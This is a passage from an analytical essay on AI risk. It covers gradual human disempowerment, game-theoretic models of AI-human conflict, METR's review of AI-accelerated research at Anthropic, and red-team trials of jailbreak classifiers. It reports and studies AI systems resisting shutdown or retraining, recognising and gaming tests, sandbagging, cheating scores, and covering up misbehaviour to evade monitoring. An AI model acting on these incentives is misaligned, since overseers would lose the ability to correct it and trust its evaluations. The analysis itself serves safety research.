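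He accepted that the bargain would be harder if AI let small companies or countries match the great powers before those powers could stop them. He also thought it possible, but unlikely, that the United States and China would knowingly take enormous risks despite good advice.

Critch was less confident. He put at least a 10% chance on two or more societies gradually giving up control of their technology this century until humanity died out, and at most about 3% on a takeover by a single power. He thought groups within each society that favoured faster production could gain influence in steps too small to prompt an international agreement.

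Shulman's argument works better against extinction than against a loss of influence. The directors in the pallet example already know what their AI could tell them, but knowing it doesn't help because neither firm can control the other. Political leaders may also have little reason to act. A ruler who no longer needs workers or soldiers might welcome the change, and an obedient AI would help that ruler keep power.

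Greenblatt raised a similar objection to *Gradual Disempowerment* on LessWrong in 2025. He doubted that the process it describes would happen if developers could align each system with their intentions at little extra cost. He did worry that a few people might use aligned AI to gain far more power than everyone else, but thought this was a separate problem that needed different precautions.

### The cost of keeping people in charge

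Christiano's main reply to Critch was that looking after people would cost very little in a rich, automated economy. Suppose one investor saves 95% of their income and spends the rest on human needs, while everyone else saves 99%. Christiano estimated that this investor's share of the world's wealth would fall by only about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. Governments redistribute more than that through taxes, so a society could easily afford to support its people.

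Keeping people in charge could cost much more than feeding and housing them. Suppose human review makes one group of companies grow at a rate a fifth lower than everyone else's. When the rest of the economy has grown 10,000-fold, those companies will have grown about 1,600-fold, leaving them with 16% of their original share of the economy. If review halves their growth rate, they will have grown only 100-fold and kept 1% of their original share. Christiano's point still holds for human welfare, but a small, lasting difference in growth rate would be enough to shift control to companies that don't wait for human review.

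Nobody knows how large that difference will be. If an AI can explain its plans briefly and honestly, people may be able to supervise it with occasional checks. Competition may also be weaker than Critch assumed. One reader of his post pointed out that large companies can stay inefficient for a long time and that customers may object to automation. A company with loyal customers or a local monopoly could keep its staff for years after it became cheaper to replace them.

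### Laws that apply to every firm

Another fair reply is that a company's safety policy need not cover every danger. Anthropic describes the RSP as only one part of its approach to safety and says that its usage policy and research on AI's effects on society deal with other concerns. This is a good answer to a complaint about ordinary job losses, but it is less convincing for a permanent loss of human control, because Anthropic's definition of catastrophic risk includes the destabilisation of global systems.

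Even so, an AI company could not prevent the outcome by refusing to sell software that replaces managers, since its customers could buy from someone else. Governments can set rules that apply to every company. A law requiring a director to approve each deal would cost both pallet makers $4 a batch, so neither would be at a disadvantage.

Taxes could replace much of the income that people lose. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood suggest that governments could tax consumption more as wages shrink. If AI systems later absorbed much of the economy's output, governments might have to tax those systems directly. But people who live on government payments can't bargain by withholding their labour. Redistribution would therefore protect their standard of living more than their influence, unless it also gave them ownership or stronger political rights.

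Besides prices, competition law would need to consider whether customers could still switch suppliers and whether anyone could still hold the companies to account. In the pallet example, prices fall by a fifth, so a regulator who looks only at benefits to consumers would probably approve.

National laws face the problem in Critch's third version of the story, because foreign firms without an approval rule could undercut both pallet makers. Zwetsloot and Dafoe noted that no authority above governments can impose such a rule on all of them. Governments would have to agree on the problem and where to draw the line, and find ways to detect and punish violations. They have done this before, at least for a time, with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer. But missiles and ozone-destroying chemicals are easier to define than the point at which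 a company has handed too many decisions to its AI.

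## The case that humans and AI systems would still have reason to fight

People could lose their influence over the economy without violence. But in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that humans and AI systems with different goals could also fight a catastrophic war, even if neither side had misjudged the other. A company could face this danger even if it knew its model's goals exactly.

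### Why each side would strike first

Salib and Goldstein consider moderately powerful AI systems that plan strategically and whose goals partly differ from people's. They leave out weak systems, which humans can switch off, and systems so strong that they could defeat humanity with almost no losses. An AI in the wide range between these might win a fight but could also lose it.

Under current law, an AI is its developer's property. Suppose its goals overlap with the developer's by 40%, and a replacement's would overlap by 80%. The developer will want to retrain the old model or shut it down, as software companies routinely do. The AI can't pursue its goals once that happens, so it has a reason to resist. If it does, the police and perhaps the army will side with the developer, so the AI has a reason to disable them too. Neither side gains much from a limited attack, because an opponent that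 survives can strike back.

In the model, each side can either attack the other, by trying to disempower it permanently, or leave it alone. Shutting down, retraining or totally controlling the AI all count as human attacks. Each cell gives the AI's payoff first and the humans' second.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| **AI leaves humans alone** | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

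If the AI expects humans to leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by keeping the peace. If it expects an attack, it gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by keeping the peace. It does better by attacking in both cases, and so do the humans. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would get 3,000 each if both kept the peace. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and mutual attack is its only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of choices that neither side would want to change on its own.

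Only the order of the numbers matters. It reflects the assumptions that a winner gains the loser's resources, that fighting destroys some of them, and that striking first is better than defending.

Threatening to punish the AI would not help, because it already expects to be shut down. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that a right not to be deleted would be enough. In their example, humans exploit the AI but treat it well enough that its payoff for obeying is 1,500, which is more than it would get by rebelling, and humans keep 3,500. But if a one-sided attack yielded 3,999 instead of 5,000, this arrangement would fail, because the AI would need more than 1,000 to obey and humans would want to keep more than 3,000, which together exceed the total available.

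### How trade is meant to keep the peace

Salib and Goldstein would instead let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue people who damage them, as companies can. Courts could then enforce small bargains between humans and AI systems. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it liked. Courts could not enforce a contract not to fight, because the winner of a war would leave no court able to do so.

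Each trade in the model is worth only 3 to each side, but trade can continue while an attack ends the game. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001. If both expect to trade for longer than that, neither gains by attacking a peaceful partner.

This calculation values a trade far in the future the same as one today. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting future trades would generally only mean that more of them were needed. But discounting also caps the total. If each trade counts for 0.1% less than the one before, even endless trade is worth only 3,000, so attacking is still the better choice. The total passes 5,000 only if the discount is below 0.06% per trade. An AI that expected its developer to replace it within months would discount the future heavily.

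Trade also leaves mutual attack as a second equilibrium, because a side that expects an attack still does better by fighting. If each side makes one choice for the whole future, the confidence it needs in the other depends on how much lasting trade is worth:

| Value of lasting trade to each side | How sure each must be that the other will trade |
|---|---|
| 5,001 | 99.9% |
| 6,000 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 17% |
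| 50,000 | 2% |

To build that confidence, Salib and Goldstein would grant the rights early, while humans could still take an AI's work by force. Giving up something valuable would show that humans meant to cooperate.

They also cite evidence that trade helps prevent conflict among people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today, and one review found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as with conflict. But none of those trading partners could copy itself or quickly learn to do all of the other's work. Trade doesn't always prevent war among people either, since Britain and Germany traded heavily before they went to war in 1914.

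### What better tests would change

War wastes resources that both sides want, so it is puzzling that rational opponents ever fight. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon showed that, under very broad conditions, there is a settlement both sides would prefer to war. Salib and Goldstein give an example in which war destroys 20% of everything at stake and each side has an even chance of winning. Each side then expects to get 40% by fighting, so both gain from any split that gives each more than 40%.

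Fearon found essentially two reasons why rational states might still fight. They may have private information about their strength or resolve and an incentive to misrepresent it, or they may be unable to promise credibly to keep a bargain.

An RSP can help when private information would otherwise lead to a fight. Suppose war would destroy 20% of the total, and humans think the AI has a 50% chance of winning, while the AI privately puts its chance at 80%. Humans then expect 40% of the total from fighting and the AI expects 64%. These add up to more than 100%, so no split can satisfy both. If tests revealed the true chance and both sides accepted it, they could bargain over how to share the 20% that war would destroy.

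In Salib and Goldstein's first table, both sides know all the payoffs and attack anyway, so a test that ruled out deception would not change the result. Information matters more once trade is possible. If lasting trade is worth 6,000 and a test raises humans' confidence in the AI from 40% to 60%, their best choice changes from attacking to trading. But the AI needs the same confidence in humans, and an RSP tests only the AI.

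Tests help least when power is shifting. Suppose humans could gain 5,000 by defeating the AI today. If they trade instead, each side will earn 3,000 over the next 1,000 trades, but by then the AI will be stronger. It could then gain another 5,000 by attacking, while further trade would be worth only 2,000 to it because it will have learned to do most of the work it used to buy from people.

Humans would accept a reliable promise to keep trading, because they would eventually earn more than 5,000. The AI would make that promise to avoid being shut down today, but it will do better by breaking it once it is stronger. Humans can foresee this, so they expect no more than 3,000 from peace and attack now. This can happen even if the AI has never lied, and accurate tests could bring the attack forward by showing humans how fast they are losing their advantage.

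Salib and Goldstein argue that rights to trade avoid this trap because both sides gain from them. In this example, their argument would hold only if trade stayed valuable to the AI after it became stronger.

Powell (2006) argued that disputes that seem to leave no room for compromise are also commitment problems. A model can't be partly deleted, for example, but the sides in a dispute over deleting it could draw lots instead of fighting if each trusted the other to accept the result.

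An RSP's safeguards can change the payoffs as well as the information. Suppose better controls cut the AI's gain from a surprise attack from 5,000 to 2,500. The AI would now rather live in peace than attack peaceful humans. But humans would still gain by shutting it down, and it would still get 1,000 by fighting back and nothing by submitting. The controls prevent a war only if they make resistance worse for the AI than submission. That is possible with weak models, and a company could avoid the game entirely by not building stronger ones until it could control them. Salib and Goldstein think a law requiring this might be wise, but they see political, geostrategic and practical barriers to passing one.

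### Deals with AI systems too weak to win

Some AI safety researchers want to bargain with misaligned models before the balance of power shifts. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* considers models that secretly work against their developers but have little chance of taking over. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* explained that a company could offer such a model money or computing power in return for working in good faith or turning itself in.

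Suppose a model would value a successful takeover at 100 and has a 2% chance of achieving one. If it trusts the company completely, it should accept any payment worth more than 2. If it thinks there is only a 10% chance that the company will pay, the offer has to exceed 20. A model with a 50% chance of taking over would want more than 50 even if it trusted the company completely. A commenter on *Making deals with early schemers* pointed out that some models might accept much less, because beyond a certain point they would gain little from extra resources.

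Models have good reason to doubt the offer. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* notes that humans have a lot of control over what an AI sees, and therefore over what it can believe. This is a problem for RSPs, because a company that tests its models with invented scenarios gives them reason to suspect that a real offer is another test.

*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* suggests prioritizing deals that both sides can complete soon and check, so that less depends on long-term promises. A commenter on Nardo's *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* (2025) discussed another idea, a foundation that would look after the AI's interests, with some legal remedy if its trustees betrayed those interests.

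Deals of this kind could make an RSP's tests more informative, because a model's confession would show the company what the tests missed. They do less to solve the commitment problem, because a deal with today's model doesn't bind a stronger successor with different goals.

### If AI systems are aligned with their owners

The game assumes misaligned goals, so it would no longer apply if alignment succeeded. Even partial alignment might be enough to prevent a fight. Suppose the AI values each unit that humans gain 0.3 times as much as a unit of its own. If humans attack and it submits, it gets nothing directly, but the humans' 5,000 is worth 1,500 to it. If it fights, it gets 1,000 directly plus 300 for the humans' 1,000, or 1,300 in all, so it will let them shut it down. With these payoffs, the AI submits to an attack if it values human gains at more than a quarter of its own. The AI in Salib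 and Goldstein's example, whose goals overlap 40% with those of humans, might not fight at all if overlapping goals work like this.

But *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, notes that aligning AI systems with different people does not prevent conflict if those people's interests diverge. The payoff table could equally describe two rival states, each with a perfectly obedient AI. If each state does best by striking first, its AI will help it do so.

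Hammond and colleagues list military use as one setting for conflict. Three contributors to their report had helped with *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), an experiment in which language models ran eight invented countries in a simulated crisis. All five models tested escalated in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to start arms races and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. The models are now old, and no human leaders could overrule them. The experiment shows that models can escalate while acting for someone else, but not that a commitment problem caused the escalation.

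Governments might also fight over AI before anyone builds a dangerous system. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's two causes to countries racing to build superintelligence, and treats commitment as the greater problem. A country about to gain overwhelming power can't easily convince its rivals that it won't use that power against them, so they have a reason to attack first.

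Companies could test for some of these dangers. Hammond and colleagues observe that developers now test AI systems in isolation, though the systems will soon interact, and recommend testing several agents together. Such tests could find models that escalate needlessly, but could not give rival owners a reason to trust each other.

### Trading with a much stronger AI

Salib and Goldstein use the economic idea of comparative advantage to argue that an AI could have reason to trade with people even if it were better than them at every job. A tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could prepare her own tax return in half an hour, but would lose $500 of paid work. She does better to hire an accountant for $300, even though the accountant is slower. An AI that was short of computer chips might likewise pay people to maintain its servers and save its chips for more valuable work.

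Whether an AI would have reason to fight humans depends on what it is short of. People don't need advanced chips to live, but they do need energy. If energy were the AI's main constraint, it would have a reason to take the energy people were using, because it could do the work more efficiently than they could.

Comparative advantage also shows only that trade is better than doing the work alone. The lawyer gains $200 by hiring the accountant, but she could gain more by taking everything the accountant owned, if nothing stopped her. The AI has reason to keep the peace only if what it would gain from trade plus what it would lose in a war exceeds what it could seize. A much stronger AI could win with few losses, and Salib and Goldstein accept that rights would make no difference to one that was strong enough. They suggest that humans could keep war damaging for AIs by preparing to cripple advanced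 chip production in an emergency.

### Rights and the off-switch

An AI with property could spend it on more computing power, weapons or political influence. Salib and Goldstein concede that rights could help a moderately powerful AI become unbeatable, but argue that they would reduce the danger overall. Their argument relies on conflict being practically certain without rights, in which case granting rights can at worst delay the conflict. If a company could probably have kept the AI under control without granting rights, granting them might create a danger that the company would have avoided.

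Salib and Goldstein would therefore deny AI systems broad privacy rights and the right to improve or copy themselves freely. They would also impose duties on AI systems, such as disclosing how they use computing power. Fines could deter an AI that has money to lose. But humans would have to remain strong enough to collect them, which is uncertain when power is shifting.

*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) addresses the worry that giving AI systems rights would make it illegal to shut down a dangerous one. It argues that courts could allow a temporary shutdown by balancing the AI's rights against human safety, as they balance human rights that conflict. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) notes that an AI, unlike a person, can be taken offline for a time without permanent harm.

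*Against Coercion* (2026) would give AI systems inalienable ownership of their weights and of the computing resources they need to exist. A company could then hardly retrain or delete a model without its consent, although it might need to do so to make the model safe. This right also resembles the right not to be deleted, which Salib and Goldstein rejected partly because humans would be tempted to withdraw it.

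### Assumptions about the two sides

The prediction of war depends on a large reward for striking first. If each side's payoff for attacking a peaceful opponent were 2,500 instead of 5,000, each would rather leave the other alone as long as it expected the same in return. Peace would then be possible without contracts or courts. Nobody has measured these payoffs, and they would depend on how well people could defend networks, laboratories and power supplies.

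The model also treats humanity as one player and all AI systems as another. Copies of a single AI system might well act together. But AI systems with different goals could report or oppose each other, and *Against Coercion* predicts that they would want legal protection from one another as well as from people. That would make an AI attack less likely to succeed.

Divisions among humans make peace with AI systems harder to keep. A company that shuts down an AI gets the benefit of replacing it, while everyone shares the risk of retaliation. One government could honour an AI's contracts while another seized its property, so the AI could not rely on a promise from any single company or country.

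## Whether tests show the danger in time

People can control an AI system, bargain with it or decline to build it only while they have a fairly good idea of what it can do, and a responsible scaling policy (RSP) depends on the same knowledge. In the worked example based on Christiano's tenfold estimate, the share of dangers that the tests missed limited how much a policy could reduce risk. That share should include dangers that tests reveal too late for anyone to respond.

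Anthropic's automated research threshold is unusually well documented in public. In February 2026, the company was struggling to rule out that its best model had crossed an easier threshold, and by November it had declared that the automated research threshold had been met.

### What counts as doubled progress

According to Zinner, Anthropic wrote in November that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem close to replacing its research staff, so the November finding concerns the rate of progress. Doubling that rate means making two years' normal progress in one, with AI plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the gain.

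Progress in AI compounds, so doubling the rate does much more than double the result. Suppose effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year. Two normal years would multiply it by 9 × 9, or 81, so a company would need an 81-fold increase in one year to double its rate of progress. An 18-fold increase would mean progress at only about 1.3 times the normal rate.

Anthropic compares its pace of progress with what it would expect without much help from AI, and with the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help. It doesn't count a doubling in pace that came mainly from hiring more people or buying more chips. The trend must also look likely to speed up progress further if it continues.

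In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it meant a doubling of progress in AI capabilities, and that doubling its researchers' productivity would not be enough. Researchers who work faster may still have to wait for computers to run their experiments. In a hypothetical case where progress rose with the square root of researchers' output, they would have to quadruple their output to double progress.

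Researcher productivity may well have passed the lower mark. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated from this that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's total output, though some of his colleagues disagree. His calculation assumes that the new code was as good and as concise as the old.

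### The evidence from February to August

Until February 2026, Anthropic also had a lower research threshold, which a model would cross if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. On 10 February, the company decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it. It admitted that ruling out this capability with confidence was becoming harder and relied on more subjective judgements than it wanted. It also published a report on the model's potential for sabotage, as it had promised for any model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

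Outsiders could not easily check those judgements. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that Anthropic's February Risk Report relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including internal tests of AI research, monitoring for signs of acceleration and a survey of how its staff used the model.

METR (2026) thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its small sample and coarse questions. In its May review, METR judged that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion. It also objected that the company had overlooked the possibility of AI greatly speeding up research before being able to do all of it. By November, METR was reporting that AI was speeding up research in roughly this way.

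The next Risk Report came out on 14 August. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, noted that it covered events only up to 15 July, a delay that would have seemed fine a year earlier. Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with noticeably less conviction, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for cybersecurity readers. Anthropic's best task-based tests had saturated, meaning models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to distinguish a strong model from a stronger one.

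Anthropic wrote in August that its leading indicators suggested an acceleration of less than twofold. It was fairly confident that causes other than AI had produced the speed-up during 2025, but thought AI had since played a key part in keeping progress fast. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that the company believed AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

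METR (2026) published its review of that assessment on 5 November. Using figures from the private version, it calculated that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.97. Anthropic's "less than a factor of 2" was therefore literally consistent with its own figures, but readers of the public version could hardly have guessed how close the factor was to 2. METR thought the public version understated the acceleration. It found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

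### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

On the same day, METR published a broader assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. They saw test scores for unreleased models, data on computing power and staffing, records of spending on AI agents, and Anthropic's forecasts for a future model. They also interviewed roughly 15 key Anthropic employees.

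METR's main public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests on a single scale. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic made as much benchmark progress in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025.

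The unreleased models made a large difference to the result. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, with training runs that finished between July and October. The unreleased models rule out the view that the rate of progress had not changed, apart from a single jump with Claude Mythos. thezvi pointed out that someone looking only at public models could still argue for that view.

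| Source of the estimate | What it measures | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Opus 5.5 system card | Speed-up reported in September | At least 1.5 times |
| Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 system card | Progress, without the newest internal models | 1.7 times |
| METR's review of the August Risk Report | Acceleration implied by Anthropic's private figures | 1.97 times |
| METR's broader assessment | Index scores, including unreleased models | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) |
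| Judgement of METR's researchers | Progress on well-specified tasks, October 2026 | About 2 times (1.3 to 3 would not surprise them) |
| Informal polls of Anthropic's staff | Their own productivity with the best internal model | About 12 times |

The staff figure is the least reliable. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because employees answered with little effort and an individual's speed-up does not carry over to the whole company. In a separate METR survey (2026), respondents reported that AI tools made their work a median of three times as fast but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had already questioned a lower figure from Anthropic. Taken literally, that figure would mean the AI was as useful as having every technical employee do four hours' work in each hour, which Redwood thought very unlikely.

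METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It attributed around 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though with great uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). AI was mostly assisting researchers rather than doing whole projects alone, but METR saw some signs that autonomous work would soon matter more.

The 80% matters because whether Anthropic had doubled its pace depends on the baseline. If it means four-fifths of the extra speed, Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI, and AI raised that to 1.9, a factor of 1.6. By October, then, Anthropic had about doubled its past pace, but probably not the pace it would have had without AI. Anthropic's definition involves both comparisons, so people who accept METR's numbers can still disagree about whether it had crossed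 the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who also works at METR, read the assessment and the policy and thought it had.

METR also warned that the index measures tasks whose results are easy to check, so it may overstate the improvement in other work. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent rate look faster by comparison. But METR may have underestimated the speedup from further automation. It saw no evidence of a major bottleneck in the next 12 months, but its view of possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the work.

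Outsiders can't settle these questions because Anthropic redacted a report of about 100 pages, removing most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and disclose that they depended on redacted material. In a statement carried in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster.

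That is a reasonable ground for withholding research methods from the public, but the public then has to trust METR. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes that METR takes no payment for its work, though AI companies give it free access to models. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports better terms for a separate project. In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to that of its own risk assessors and agreed that they could publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions.

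### The finding of 10 November

Anthropic's warnings to investors became stronger over about two weeks. In its original share filing on 26 October, Anthropic wrote that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, the company added that it had previously failed to identify one in time, and that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it announced that it had met the threshold.

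Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) dates the release of Mythos 5.2 to the day before. The policy lets Anthropic count a doubling it expects but has not yet observed, so the company could announce the finding without believing that this model had met the threshold.

This makes an earlier warning possible but harder to check. Anthropic did not tell investors which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when. It kept its forecasts, among other material, out of METR's public assessment. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. McCandlish had promised on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stood in relation to the policy.

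A warning rule based on expectations also depends on accurate forecasts, and some well-informed people had recently forecast badly. According to thezvi, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, and METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration either. If Anthropic's forecasters had shared those views in January, the rule would have given them no reason to issue a warning.

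### Why benchmark trends lag

Anthropic told investors that much of its evidence came from lagging indicators. A researcher who gets a better AI assistant today may find a better training method next month. The company then has to test the method, use it in a training run and score the finished model. A single high score might be luck, so the company needs several models before it can be confident that the trend has changed.

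Suppose an index of test scores normally rises by one point a month, and research doubles in speed on 1 January. New ideas take four months to reach a finished model. The table shows how far the index has risen since 1 January.

| Date | Expected on the old trend | Finished models | What research already done will produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 May | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| 1 August | 7 | 10 | 18 |
| 1 November | 10 | 16 | 24 |

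In May, the scores look normal. In August, they are three points above the old trend, which could be chance if models often land a few points above or below it. By November, the gap is hard to dismiss as chance, but the company has been working at double speed for ten months and has another eight points of progress on the way.

Publication adds to the delay. Nearly four months passed between the cut-off date of Anthropic's August report and METR's public statement that the company might have crossed the threshold by then. At 1.9 times the old rate of progress, Anthropic would have done in that time what used to take about seven months.

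Tests before a product release can't remove this delay, because a model can speed up research as soon as a company's own staff start using it. METR argued in January 2025 that testing before deployment was not an adequate way to manage AI risks, because models could be dangerous before they were deployed.

The amount of code that AI writes, spending on AI agents and researchers' own reports can all change within weeks of a better model's arrival. But these signs measure activity, and nobody has a reliable way to estimate progress from them. A company therefore has to rely on weak evidence or wait for stronger evidence.

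### When a model recognises a test

Tests can also miss the danger if a model behaves differently when it knows it is being tested. Developers often test for sabotage by inventing a situation in which the model could do harm and watching what it does. A model that recognizes the test, an ability called evaluation awareness, might behave well there and still do harm in real work.

Even many clean results can mean very little if the model recognises most of the tests. If a model passes 300 independent tests without attempting sabotage, its testers can normally be about 95% confident that it would attempt it less than 1% of the time. But suppose it recognises 270 of the tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other 30 are evidence of how it would behave in real use, and from those the testers can rule out only rates above about 10% with the same confidence.

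Testers can't reliably correct their results for the model recognising tests, because they don't know how many it recognised. They can look for suspicion in its written reasoning, but a model may recognise a test without writing that down. Anthropic therefore needs evidence other than staged tests to support its argument that severe, hidden misalignment is very unlikely.

Tests of ability are less vulnerable to deception by the model, because further training can bring out abilities that a model hides, as Hubinger argued in 2023. But a capable model that deliberately scored badly could make progress look slower than it was and delay a finding that its developer had crossed the research threshold. Researchers who used the model every day might notice that it performed better in their work than on the tests.

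Cheating can instead inflate scores, because a model that satisfies the scoring program without doing the task will look more capable than it is. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6, it used its own software tests to form an impression of how readily recent Claude models cheat.

Developers can avoid staged situations by monitoring a model's real work, but then they learn of harmful behaviour only once it has begun. They also need records that the model can't alter. In October 2026, METR warned that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and recommended that developers protect their monitoring tools as critical security infrastructure.

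### How much time a low threshold buys

Late detection matters less if the threshold is well below the level of ability at which a catastrophe becomes possible. Anthropic's first policy relied on such a margin. Its tests were supposed to give warning while a model would still need six times as much effective compute to become dangerous. In 2024, the company admitted that its tests in one field had not been designed to establish that margin, and that its techniques could not predict the margin with confidence. It thought the risk was minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly at the time.

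This kind of margin runs out sooner as progress speeds up. The table assumes ninefold progress in a normal year, as given earlier, and a detection delay of 3.7 months, the time between the August report's cut-off date and METR's review.

| Rate of progress | Yearly increase in effective compute | Time to use up a sixfold margin | Time left after the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 9-fold | 9.8 months | 6.1 months |
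| Doubled | 81-fold | 4.9 months | 1.2 months |
| Tripled | 729-fold | 3.3 months | None |

At the normal rate, a company would still have half a year to strengthen its safeguards. At double that rate, it would have about five weeks, far less than Karnofsky thought Anthropic would need to protect its models against state-backed thieves.

Anthropic's actual margin is unknown and may be much larger. Doubled progress is not itself a catastrophe, people still direct the company's research, and Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low in August. Even if Anthropic crossed the threshold in July, nobody has shown that the delay caused harm. This is some evidence that the threshold was low enough for that summer's models.

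It is weaker evidence about the next ones, because the danger at this threshold is that progress will keep accelerating. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) notes that, in some economic models, automated research could compress many years of progress into months. Benjamin Todd, quoted by thezvi, extrapolated Anthropic's internal figures and found that AI might be doing nearly all of the company's research by the end of 2027. The policy has no higher research threshold that would give a second warning before then.

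Anthropic could also gain time by responding before it is sure of the danger, as it did when it turned on its ASL-3 safeguards against biological weapons. Doing the same for automated research would cause some false alarms, and most of the researchers closest to the evidence thought that an alarm in July would have been one. But the safeguards Anthropic plans for this threshold, such as better security and fuller records of what its AI systems do, would be useful even after a false alarm.

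## Whether the safeguards reduce misuse and deception

Responding early to a possible danger helps only if the safeguards work. The best evidence on this comes from Anthropic's protections against biological weapons, because the company has been paying people to try to break them since 2024 and has published results. There is much less evidence on deception, because nobody can count the cases that go undetected.

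### What Anthropic switched on in May 2025

Claude Opus 4 was the first model Anthropic released under ASL-3, which it applied as a precaution. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) states that the first version of the protections would almost certainly have faults.

The main defence against misuse is a set of classifiers, which can cut off an answer halfway through. To train them, Anthropic writes a list of allowed and forbidden kinds of content and has a model produce examples of each. The list allows recipes for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas. In May 2025 the classifiers covered only biological weapons.

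Anthropic's classifiers are meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which get detailed answers to most of the dangerous questions in a field. Experts told Anthropic that making a weapon that could cause a catastrophe is a long process with many chances to fail, so a novice would need help repeatedly, and a single leaked fact would not be enough. Anthropic aims to strengthen the classifiers within days or weeks of finding a jailbreak that gets past them.

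Anthropic's security measures included more than 100 new controls. Employees who want access to the model weights need a second person's approval, a physical key and a reason, and their access expires. A more experimental control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Stealing a hypothetical one terabyte of weights would take about 28 hours at 10 megabytes a second, but more than 11 days at one megabyte a second, which would give the security team much longer to notice. Anthropic called its first limits preliminary. It cited audits, certifications and simulated attacks in support of its security, but gave no results comparable to those from its classifier trials.

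### Attacks on the classifiers

In the first trial, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (*Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025) invited 405 people to attack a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They offered up to $15,000 for a single method that would make the model answer ten forbidden questions. About 183 people actively took part, and together they spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months. None of them got the model to answer all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give.

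That prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which announced the research, also describes a cheaper version that cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-written attacks from 86% to 4.4% and added 23.7% to computing costs. Anthropic then let the public attack a guarded model for a week. Of the 339 people who tried, four got answers to all eight questions, and one of them had a universal jailbreak. The demonstration was easier than a real attack because participants could learn at once from a grading program whether an answer was detailed enough, and because Anthropic didn't fix any weaknesses during the week.

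Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tested newer designs. The first was a classifier that reads each answer together with the question. The next added a classifier that uses less compute in front of the first, so that only suspicious conversations reached the original classifier. In the final version, the first check is a probe, a program that uses very little compute to read the model's internal activity as the model writes. The table counts "high-risk vulnerabilities", meaning attacks that got more than five of eight forbidden questions answered in at least half the detail of an unguarded model. Anthropic published the count for the final version.

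| Classifier system | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on questions and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 |
| Question and answer read together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 |
| Two stages with probes | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 |

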